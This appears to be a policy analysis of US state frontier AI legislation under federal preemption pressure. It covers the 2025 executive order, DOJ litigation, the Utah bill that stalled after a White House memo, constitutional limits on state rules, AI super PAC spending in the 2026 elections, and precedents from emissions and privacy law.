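The federal government threatened to override state AI laws for much of the time states were writing them. Congress considered a moratorium in 2025, and that December President Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state laws. The counts of enacted and failed bills therefore don't show what states would do without federal pressure. Even if the threats stopped, the Constitution would limit what states could require of developers.

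### The executive order of December 2025

The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for action against state laws until Congress creates one. It does not itself preempt any state law, as VanDruff and Gorecki (2025) noted in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*. It gave federal agencies five main tasks:

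- The Attorney General would create a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, including any that make developers disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- Commerce would also deny the listed states some leftover money from a federal broadband program, as far as the law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws.
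- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

The FCC's task is the most direct threat to the frontier laws, which mostly impose disclosure duties. But the FCC may not be able to set a disclosure standard without new legislation, because Congress gave it authority over communications by wire and radio, not over how companies develop AI models. The order names only one state law, Colorado's, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination.

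### What the agencies have done since

Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Attorney General set up the task force in a January 9, 2026, memo to staff, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026).

On April 9, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the Colorado law, and the Department of Justice moved to join the case. This was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups but allowed some discrimination meant to advance diversity (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging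 Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*).

Colorado's legislators replaced the state's AI Act weeks before it would have taken effect on June 30, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The Justice Department's intervention in xAI's lawsuit against the act may have contributed, but legislators were already trying to amend the act, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the state's own attorney general as skeptical of it. In August the department also backed xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photos, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

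In both cases the department supported a lawsuit that a company had already filed, and neither law concerns catastrophic risk. An equal protection claim would not work against a duty to publish a safety framework, because such a duty does not treat any group of people differently.

The task force's work also now extends beyond suing states. A broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which will lead AI prosecutions, is set to absorb the existing one, according to *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026). ("Super intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI since September.) In December, the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI.

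The other agencies moved slowly. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that Commerce and the FTC had missed their March 11 deadlines. Commerce still had not published its list in late June, and the FCC does not have to start work until 90 days after Commerce publishes it. The FTC proposed its policy statement on July 1, almost four months late, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The FTC (2026) considers a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, had already argued that the agency has little power to override state law. The statement hardly affects frontier laws, because they don't require developers to change their models' outputs.

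The funding threat is also unresolved. In June the head of the broadband program told Congress that she had made "no final decision" on tying money to state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). By late September her agency had not released the condition, and states were waiting for up to $21 billion (Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026)). The delay weakens the threat because states without AI laws are also waiting for their money.

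California and Illinois were also the last two states without final agreements for the program's first round of funding. In June, a California congresswoman asked whether the administration was treating her state differently, and the agency's head denied it. New York's plan had been approved despite the state's frontier AI law, so the delays are weak evidence of retaliation over AI.

### The White House and Utah's HB 286

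Federal pressure most clearly affected Utah's HB 286, Doug Fiefia's frontier bill on safety and child protection plans. The bill won unanimous support in a House committee, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026).

On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported. Its one-sentence *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but gives no legal objection and proposes no changes. Days later the Utah House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote (Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026)).

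The timing suggests that the memo stopped the bill, although the bill might have failed later for other reasons despite its unanimous committee vote. The House speaker said he understood the administration's concerns, and an advocate for the bill told Axios that the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

The White House opposed the bill despite its child safety provisions, even though Trump's order exempts otherwise lawful child safety rules from the preemption he asks Congress to enact. Utah's separate bill on companion chatbots kept advancing at the same time. The White House seems to have objected to the duties on frontier developers.

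### Which way the threat biases the record

The threat probably deterred some other Republican legislators. Florida's House speaker, who said he shared the White House's view, refused to bring up an AI bill that the state Senate had passed and Governor Ron DeSantis supported, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Brennen found that 29 states had enacted an AI law by July 1, 2026, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025.

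The broadband money doesn't explain that drop well. If it did, the states with the most to lose should have avoided passing AI laws. States without new AI laws did have more of this money at stake, an average of $921 million against $742 million for states with them. But Brennen calculated that the gap would reverse if California were counted among the enacting states, where it has belonged since September at the latest.

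The threat may also have provoked legislators. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to protest the pressure on Utah and other states. The rise in AI bills in 2026 is weaker evidence, because the number had already nearly doubled the year before, though The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026) presented the rise as defiance of Trump.

A deadline could also make states hurry. A law already in force gives a state something to defend in Congress and may become the model for the federal text. Some legislators may also be more willing to vote for a strict bill if they expect Congress to displace it before any company has to comply. These effects are plausible in Illinois and California, but they are harder to demonstrate than deterrence because a bill that passes usually has many causes, whereas Utah's bill stalled within days of a memo.

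Without federal pressure, states might have enacted one or two more disclosure laws, since the failed bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee would have required little beyond disclosure. Federal threats explain much less about why states didn't enact stricter duties. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, before Congress took up a moratorium, and California's legislators dropped the audits from SB 53 three months before Trump's order. It is less clear whether federal pressure affected New York's standard of conduct, because Governor Hochul signed her agreement to remove it eight days after the order.

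The two biases also don't matter equally for a forecast. If Congress declines to preempt, the executive order stays in place unless Trump or a successor withdraws it, and the White House can keep sending memos until at least January 2029. States would therefore still face this deterrent over the next two years. Any rush to act before Congress does would fade once legislators stopped expecting a federal override. The 2026 record may therefore somewhat overstate what Democratic-led states would do over that period, but it is a fair guide to what Republican-led states would do until the White House changes its position.

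### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. In his order, Trump complains that state AI laws reach beyond state borders, and the Institute for Law & AI reads the order as telling the task force to bring dormant Commerce Clause claims.

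*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made these claims harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very cramped conditions, and nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Producers argued that the ban was invalid because it effectively controlled farms elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected that argument and upheld the dismissal of the case. A state may set conditions on products sold there, even if companies have to change how they make them.

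The case helps states that regulate frontier developers in two ways. Their laws aren't invalid merely because they affect companies in other states, and they don't discriminate on their face because they apply the same thresholds to local and outside companies.

The decision left challengers two arguments. Most of the justices kept an older test under which courts strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The Court also distinguished California's ban from laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state.

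A duty to publish a framework easily passes the burden test because a company can write one document for the whole country. A ban on deploying dangerous models in the state resembles the pork ban, although a court might give the burden more weight if the developer had to redesign a model for everyone.

A cap on training is harder to defend. Suppose California limited how much computing a company could use for AI self-improvement in a Texas data center. California could argue that the company is headquartered and makes its decisions in San Francisco, but Illinois could not make that argument. A state could instead ban the sale of any model trained in breach of the cap, which would look more like the pork ban. But a sales ban would not cover models that a company used only in-house, and California's proposed limits are largely about those models.

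### First Amendment limits on compelled disclosure

Disclosure laws have a different weakness, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been lenient when a state requires a business to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, but stricter when a state requires it to express an opinion.

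Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California show the risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it held that the state probably could not make companies assess whether their online services might expose children to harmful content, even though they would have given those assessments only to the state.

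A developer could argue that a catastrophic risk assessment is also a compelled opinion on a disputed subject. The state has a good answer, because the appeals court was worried that California was pushing companies to judge and restrict lawful speech, while the frontier laws concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A safety framework is therefore more like a safety report on a chemical plant. Incident reports are even easier to defend because they mostly state facts. The state's position is weaker when a law requires predictions, such as how likely a model is to escape control.

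If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the next two levels would also weaken, because states could not easily enforce commitments that developers no longer had to publish, and Illinois's auditors would have much less to check. A standard of conduct would survive because it doesn't depend on what a company has said. But it could raise a separate free speech problem if it stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

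### Federal security powers

The federal government controls defense and foreign policy, and state laws that interfere with either, including disclosure laws, can fail even if Congress hasn't expressly preempted them. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust, because it conflicted with the president's agreements with foreign governments on settling claims under such policies.

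A president's preference alone can't override state law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not by itself make Texas comply with an international court's ruling. To override state AI laws, the administration would need a treaty, a statute or some established presidential power behind its policy. Export controls or a defense contract would be a stronger basis than a statement that state laws slow American companies down.

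According to Brennen, the administration has already restricted or delayed the release of some leading models on security grounds. A state duty not to release a dangerous model would rarely conflict with these actions, because a developer could obey both governments by waiting. In Illinois, developers can also avoid a conflict over disclosure by redacting material for national security reasons.

If California ordered a company to stop training a model under a Defense Department contract, the state would be controlling federal work. The Ninth Circuit held in *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022) that California probably could not ban private immigration detention centers, because the ban would give the state control over a federal operation. Exempting federal contracts would remove much of this problem, but it would leave some of the most capable models outside the state's limit.

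### Would a cap on training fare worse than a reporting duty?

The cases suggest a rough ranking of the legal risks, though they concern pork, social media and insurance rather than frontier models.

| Duty | Commerce Clause | First Amendment | Federal security powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | Low | Low | Low |
| Publish frameworks and risk assessments | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Keep published commitments | Low | Indirect | Low |
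| Undergo audits | Low | Indirect, moderate for published findings | Low |
| Meet a standard of conduct | Moderate | Low, except for open weights | Low to moderate |
| Obey a cap or halt | High | Low | High |

A cap would probably fare worse overall than a reporting duty, even though it is safer under the First Amendment. A state can defend a reporting duty by pointing to its small burden and the long tradition of safety reporting, but to defend a cap it would have to justify reducing research in other states, and it may have to do so against the Justice Department. But a temporary order to contain an incident at a California company would be much easier to defend than a permanent limit on how all leading developers use their computers.

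Litigation also takes time, and a judge can suspend a law while the case proceeds. The delay matters little if the law requires an annual document. But a cap meant to slow a fast-moving line of research could lose most of its value if it were suspended for a year, even if the state eventually won.

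## Campaign spending, election results and opinion polls

While states were writing these laws, AI companies, their executives and their investors funded two rival networks of political committees. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Both work mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Their spending could change what states enact by defeating legislators who write strict bills or deterring others from writing them. Public opinion could counter this pressure, but only if voters care enough about the issue to reward or punish candidates for their positions on it.

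### Money raised and money spent

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). By April 2026 the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the other network, said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026).

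Much less than that reached voters. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the whole election cycle, according to a figure Stan takes from the writer Molly White's tracker. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on all House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), so the AI super PACs' share was about 2%.

| What the figure counts | Amount |
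|---|---|
| Raised by Leading the Future and affiliates, by their own account (April 2026) | Over $140 million |
| Raised by Public First Action, by its own account (June 2026) | Over $80 million |
| Spent by both networks in congressional primaries | $50.7 million |
| Part of that spent for or against Alex Bores | $21.3 million |
| Spent by Leading the Future in the general election | About $10 million |
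| Left in Leading the Future's accounts after the election | Just over $20 million |

The two figures on the primaries come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal filings, which also found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats.

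The industry side raised more money than the safety side, which nevertheless outspent it for a time. By late June, groups favoring regulation had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). The safety groups spent most of their money on a single race in Manhattan.

Anthropic (2026) gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that the money not be used to influence any federal, state or local election, so news reports that describe Public First as Anthropic's super PAC are only partly right. The Public First network's campaign money came from other donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to one of its super PACs, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave that committee more than $2 million,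 according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to the committee that backed Bores. As a nonprofit, it doesn't have to name its donors, so voters can't tell where most of that sum came from. The condition on Anthropic's gifts may also matter less than it seems, because a group that pays for its educational work with one donor's money can spend more of its other money on elections.

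Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and wealthy individuals gave a total of over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits in both camps. This total counts contributions and should not be read as campaign spending.

### State races and lobbying in state capitals

The spending totals above all leave out state races, which matter more for state law. WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future has funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida. The sitting governor supported the AI bill that stalled there, so the bill would lose its main champion if the next governor opposed it. Meta has its own committee for state politics, the American Technology Excellence Project. Campaigns for a state legislature usually cost far less than campaigns for Congress, so a sum that would be minor in a U.S. Senate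 race can dominate a state legislative race.

Unlike super PACs, which try to change who holds office, lobbyists try to change the bills that officeholders write, often in committee, when few voters are watching. Lobbying can also cost very little, as it did for the safety groups in Nebraska.

Judging mainly by the dates, lobbying explains the weakening of past bills better than campaign money does. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 almost a year before the super PAC Leading the Future existed. California's legislators removed the audit duty from SB 53 within weeks of the super PAC's launch, but trade associations had already been objecting to the bill for months. The evidence is less clear in New York, where Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores in November 2025, the month before Governor Hochul made her signature on his bill conditional on a rewrite. She may have noticed the campaign,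 but the accounts of her decision mention industry lobbying and not the super PAC.

### Alex Bores in New York's 12th district

Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future said it was targeting him because of that bill and spent about $8 million against him. Groups supporting him then spent more than twice as much. Estimates of the total range from Sledge's $21.3 million to Rogelberg's $27 million, probably because Sledge counts only the two main networks.

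Bores came second of five candidates. Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote; he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on new data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

It is hard to tell how the spending affected this result, because nobody can observe how the race would have gone without either network. Bores lost even though more was spent for him than against him, but Lasher was already the favorite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to help him. The spending for Bores was also largely a response to the spending against him. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began and that the backlash brought him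 within a few thousand votes of the seat. Calvin has an interest in that account, but it is at least as plausible as the idea that the attacks beat Bores.

Voters also did not have to choose between regulating AI and leaving it alone, because both leading candidates had put their names to the same frontier law. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that Dean Ball, then about to join OpenAI, suggested Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, because Lasher's position on data centers could hurt the industry more.

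### Scott Wiener in California's 11th district

Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for the San Francisco congressional seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. He finished first in the June primary. Saikat Chakrabarti, a former congressional aide, spent at least $8.8 million and came third with 18% (Mission Local (2026)). Wiener won the November election against Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed. Chan conceded the next day, when she trailed 44.5% to 55.5% (Zhou and Rivano Barros (2026)).

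This looks like a victory for the legislator who wrote the strictest frontier bill any legislature has passed, and it shows that writing such a bill need not end a political career, even in the city where many AI companies are based. But the industry did not punish him for the bill in the way it tried to punish Bores. Public First money supported him, according to The Information, and the two networks did not oppose each other in his race. The Intercept (2026) reports that two other technology donors, the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Garry Tan, were top donors to a super PAC backing him, and links their support to his opposition to two proposed wealth taxes. Larsen is also an investor in Anthropic and had pledged $3.5 million to help Bores.

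San Francisco voters may have chosen Wiener for his record on other subjects. For California, the surest consequence of his victory is that the legislature loses the member who wrote its two main frontier AI bills. Bauer-Kahan, Becker and McNerney introduced the December 2026 bills without him, so such legislation no longer depends on one person.

### Why the win rates are misleading

Super PACs can appear influential by spending on candidates who would have won anyway. White's *Election results* assesses spending by AI and cryptocurrency groups in the primaries for 88 congressional seats. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but only 72% of their dollars went to the winning side. They did well in races where they spent little, many of them presumably safe, and worse where they spent heavily because the outcome was in doubt.

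The general election went badly for the AI networks. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", but she lost. Stan reports that most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. These losses may reflect how Republicans did in close races that night more than any effect of AI money, and they don't show that the money hurt the candidates.

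The ads are another reason to be careful, because many of them had nothing to do with AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad that called a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that the group's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for fighting back against MAGA. Voters persuaded by either ad were not expressing an opinion about frontier models. A candidate who wins may still feel indebted to the ads' funders, which is presumably what the funders intend.

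In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. That is roughly true of the congressional results, but they don't show whether the money influenced politicians who were never targets.

### Deterring legislators who were never targeted

A super PAC can succeed without defeating its target if other politicians respond to the attack by working on other issues. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports Bores's warning that the spending against him would have this effect on state lawmakers. White and Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said one of the main purposes of such spending is to send a message to other politicians.

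Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, written before the midterms, describes how campaign money might influence Congress. Someone from a super PAC with $100 million phones a member's office, mentions how expensive primaries can get, and lists safety groups the office would do well to avoid. Frontier safety wins few votes, so the office gives up almost nothing by agreeing. Leicht thinks public concern about AI could even make this worse for safety groups. A super PAC can't easily defeat a popular bill on children or jobs, but it can target the frontier clauses attached to it, since few voters would miss them. He also doubts that rival money solves the problem, because safety groups can't defend everyone and many politicians would rather not have their race become a battleground, whoever wins.

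Most of what states did in 2026 doesn't fit this argument well, though the argument is a good one and should apply especially to state legislators, who run cheap campaigns with small staffs. The Illinois legislature passed an audit law with five votes against it while Leading the Future was attacking Bores. The Massachusetts Senate strengthened its frontier provisions a month after Bores lost. Doug Fiefia, the Republican whose Utah bill the White House opposed, denounced AI super PAC money in his campaign for the state Senate and won his June primary. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to repeat the kind of campaign it ran against Bores.

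The Illinois vote is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. A better reason to doubt that campaign spending strongly deters state legislators is that Bores became a target when he ran for Congress, not when he wrote a bill in Albany. Legislators who plan to stay in state office have had little to fear from the big networks so far. Those who hope to run for Congress have more reason to worry, and ambitious legislators are often the ones who take on a new and difficult subject.

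Successful deterrence is also hard to detect, because bill counts miss the standards of conduct that legislators quietly drop from drafts or never ask for. Fear of the super PACs could explain why legislators stopped proposing such standards in 2026, but so could the two governors' refusals, since legislators tend not to pursue proposals they expect to fail. The timing fits the refusals better, because the pattern was set before the super PACs had spent much money, but both could easily have contributed.

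### What polls asked and what people answered

Polls in the summer of 2024 show how much support for SB 1047 depended on how pollsters described the bill. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, found in three polls that 59% to 70% of Californian voters supported it. The institute described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favor and 46% against. It warned respondents of a new state regulator, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups, and companies and jobs leaving California.

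Neither side asked a neutral question. The think tank's question mentioned none of the bill's drawbacks, while the Chamber's described a threat to small startups, even though the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Few respondents probably knew much about SB 1047 beforehand, so each poll mainly measured reactions to its own description of the bill. Support differed by at least 31 points between the two polls, so a single poll number should not be taken as proof that the public wants, or doesn't want, a particular frontier law.

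National polls from 2026 asked about AI more generally.

| Poll | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March 2026 | Voters | Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 57% said they do |
| Blue Rose Research, by June 2026 | More than 6,000 people | Importance of 39 issues | AI ranked 29th |
| CNN, September 2026 | Americans | Fears and concerns about the growth of AI | Over 75% had them |

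Rogelberg reports the first two results, and *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports the third. The March and September questions were too different to show whether worry rose between those months, with the incidents of late July in between. Someone can be afraid of AI and still think that its benefits outweigh its risks, so the September figure might have been just as high in the spring.

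The Blue Rose ranking is the most useful of the three for predicting what politicians will do. People disliked AI but cared more about 28 other issues. AI had also risen in importance more than any other issue, so the ranking was already partly out of date when Rogelberg wrote about it. That was a month before the first of those incidents became public.

By November AI was a campaign issue, but mostly because of data centers. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Rouhandeh reports that seven in ten Americans oppose having them built nearby. Sledge attributes the networks' retreat from contested races to public anger over data centers and the threat to jobs. Legislators can answer these concerns with a moratorium on construction or a law about layoffs, without addressing catastrophic risk. Leicht had similarly predicted that public attention would go to jobs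 and children and would do little for frontier safety. The summer's incidents clearly influenced legislators, but the polls and ballot measures don't show that they influenced many voters.

### What this means for a governor with a bill to sign

A governor deciding on a frontier AI bill therefore faces a public that leans toward regulation but doesn't follow the issue closely, and a few rich donors who do. The donors' influence depends on the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported disclosure laws and the Illinois audit requirement, so a governor who signs a similar bill risks little from their political spending and can truthfully tell voters that it makes AI companies more accountable. The clearest example is Governor Pritzker's signing of the Illinois bill.

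A bill that sets a standard of conduct or creates a power to halt development is riskier to sign. Its supporters could cite polls like the AI Policy Institute's, but its opponents could run ads that closely follow the Chamber's question, and the 2024 results suggest that these would persuade many people. Vetoing it would usually lose a governor few votes, because hardly anyone chooses a governor on this issue. The main danger in a veto is that a model might cause serious harm a year later, and the governor's opponents could easily use the veto in an ad. Since the summer of 2026, that possibility no longer seems far-fetched.

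The rival networks may also partly offset each other. Leading the Future still has over $20 million it could use to threaten a governor, but the New York primary showed that attacking a candidate can bring in more money for that candidate's defense. So neither donors nor voters give a governor a compelling reason to sign or refuse a strict bill, and much depends on the governor's own view of the risks and the advice of the companies and legislators the governor trusts.

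## How states regulated earlier technologies

States have been considering frontier AI bills for only two years, too short a time to tell whether they tighten or loosen their rules, but they have regulated other technologies for much longer. California's limits on vehicle emissions grew stricter for half a century. Its 2018 privacy law also grew stricter, but most of the states that followed passed weaker laws. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first broad state law on AI, never took effect in its original form.

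### What theories of federalism predict

The most optimistic theory is the "California effect", which the political scientist David Vogel described in the 1990s. One large market can set the standard for a whole country, because companies would rather build one product that meets the strictest rule than build two. Californians spent about one in eight US consumer dollars in 2020, according to WVTF's *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (2022). Vogel told the program that German carmakers asked the European Commission for stricter emissions limits in the 1970s, since they had to meet California's anyway.

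Later research supports the theory for products that cross borders. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied 129 countries and found that they adopted car emission standards to stay competitive in export markets. But Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, examined spending on pollution control of all kinds across US states from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". This is probably because a car sold in California has to meet California's rules wherever it was made, while a steel mill in Ohio doesn't. A condition on releasing an AI model resembles the car standard, but a cap on training resembles a rule for the steel mill, so market forces would do little to spread such a cap.

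Other theories predict weak state rules. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A few AI companies would bear most of the cost of a strict law, while everyone would share the benefit of a slightly lower risk of catastrophe. Companies can also threaten to leave. Legislators take the threat seriously because California loses jobs and tax revenue when a company moves its headquarters to Texas, even though the company must still follow California's rules on what it sells there.

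Disasters can overcome these obstacles. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how Congress created a federal aviation agency in 1958 after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft, and a separate nuclear regulator after reactor accidents in Idaho and Michigan. Both examples are of federal action, so they don't show how often states respond to accidents. But they suggest that a serious AI disaster could lead to a federal law that displaces state rules, even if states had acted first.

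### Vehicle emissions

In 1959, with smog worsening over Los Angeles, California's legislature ordered state officials to set limits on car exhaust. The auto industry opposed the limits and, once they were law, argued that California was a special case. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules, the industry asked for national standards instead. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 and overrode state standards for new vehicles in 1967.

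California's members of Congress negotiated one exception to this preemption trade. California could apply for a waiver, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now has to grant unless it finds that the state's decision is arbitrary, that the state doesn't need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that the standards are inconsistent with the federal law's requirements (Congressional Research Service, *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver*, 2025). Only a state that had adopted standards before March 30, 1966 could qualify, and only California had. Congress later let other states adopt standards identical to California's if they gave manufacturers two years' notice.

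California has made more than 100 requests since 1967 to enforce its own emission standards. By early 2025, the EPA had denied one request and withdrawn one approval. By then, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards, and together with California they accounted for about 40% of new car and light truck registrations. The federal government also copied California by requiring emission controls similar to those manufacturers had first proved there (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

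California's rules on car emissions grew broader as well as stricter. The state began regulating greenhouse gases from cars under a 2002 law and later planned to phase out sales of new gasoline cars by 2035. A specialized agency, the California Air Resources Board, wrote most of these rules, so legislators didn't have to pass a new bill each time the state tightened a limit.

The phase-out led Congress to intervene again. In February 2025 the EPA reclassified three waivers as "rules", which allowed Congress to repeal them by an expedited procedure, and President Trump signed the repeals that June. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the waivers covered the phase-out, a requirement that manufacturers sell more zero-emission trucks, and limits on nitrogen oxides. The first two went beyond requiring cleaner engines and regulated what kinds of vehicles companies could sell. California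 and ten other states sued. A federal judge heard arguments in February 2026 on whether to dismiss the case, and the Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards* page listed no ruling by June.

The EPA then reclassified six more waivers. On September 2, 2026, a court ordered it to undo those changes while a second lawsuit continues, as Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California’s Vehicle Pollution Standards* reports. The order did not restore the three waivers that Congress had already repealed.

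California's vehicle emissions rules are the best historical evidence that state rules can tighten for decades, but California's authority depended on Congress. Congress protected that authority, barred every other state from writing a different standard, and took back part of California's authority when its rules became strict enough.

### Consumer privacy

California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, after a wealthy property developer agreed to withdraw a stricter ballot initiative. The act let residents see and delete the data companies held about them and stop its sale. In 2020 voters approved a second initiative, which strengthened the act and created a privacy agency to write and enforce rules. A governor can't veto a ballot initiative, so this route avoids the kind of veto that stopped SB 1047.

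California is still adding duties. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reports in *A view from DC* that the state's new rules on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, and calls the earlier provision on the subject "essentially a placeholder". Businesses above certain size thresholds that let software make decisions about jobs, loans or housing without human involvement will have to tell people in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out or appeal to a person.

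Virginia's 2021 privacy law, which Reuters reported Amazon had drafted, gave individuals no right to sue, created no new agency, and let companies escape penalties by correcting violations within 30 days. By the end of 2024 nearly twenty states had broad privacy laws, most of them modeled on Virginia's rather than California's. Exceptions included Maryland, which banned the sale of sensitive data.

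The California effect was weaker for privacy law because companies could treat Californians differently at little cost, for example by estimating where a website visitor lives and showing Californians an extra button. Industry also gave legislators in other states a ready-made bill. By passing it, they could avoid a conflict with the companies and still tell voters that they had protected privacy.

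Congress did not cause this weakening by overriding state law. A 2022 privacy bill that would have displaced most state rules passed a House committee 53 to 2 but never reached a floor vote, partly because California's leaders didn't want to lose their stronger law.

States copying frontier AI laws have so far added duties to the shared text, possibly because SB 53 was modest and gave the industry less reason to promote a weaker alternative. If California passed a law that provided for evaluators or emergency orders, companies might well offer other states an SB 53-style law as the reasonable alternative, much as Virginia's law served in the privacy debate.

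### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's act required AI developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent the systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Businesses using the systems also had to run risk-management programs and assess the systems' effects. The act passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7 in 2024, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024).

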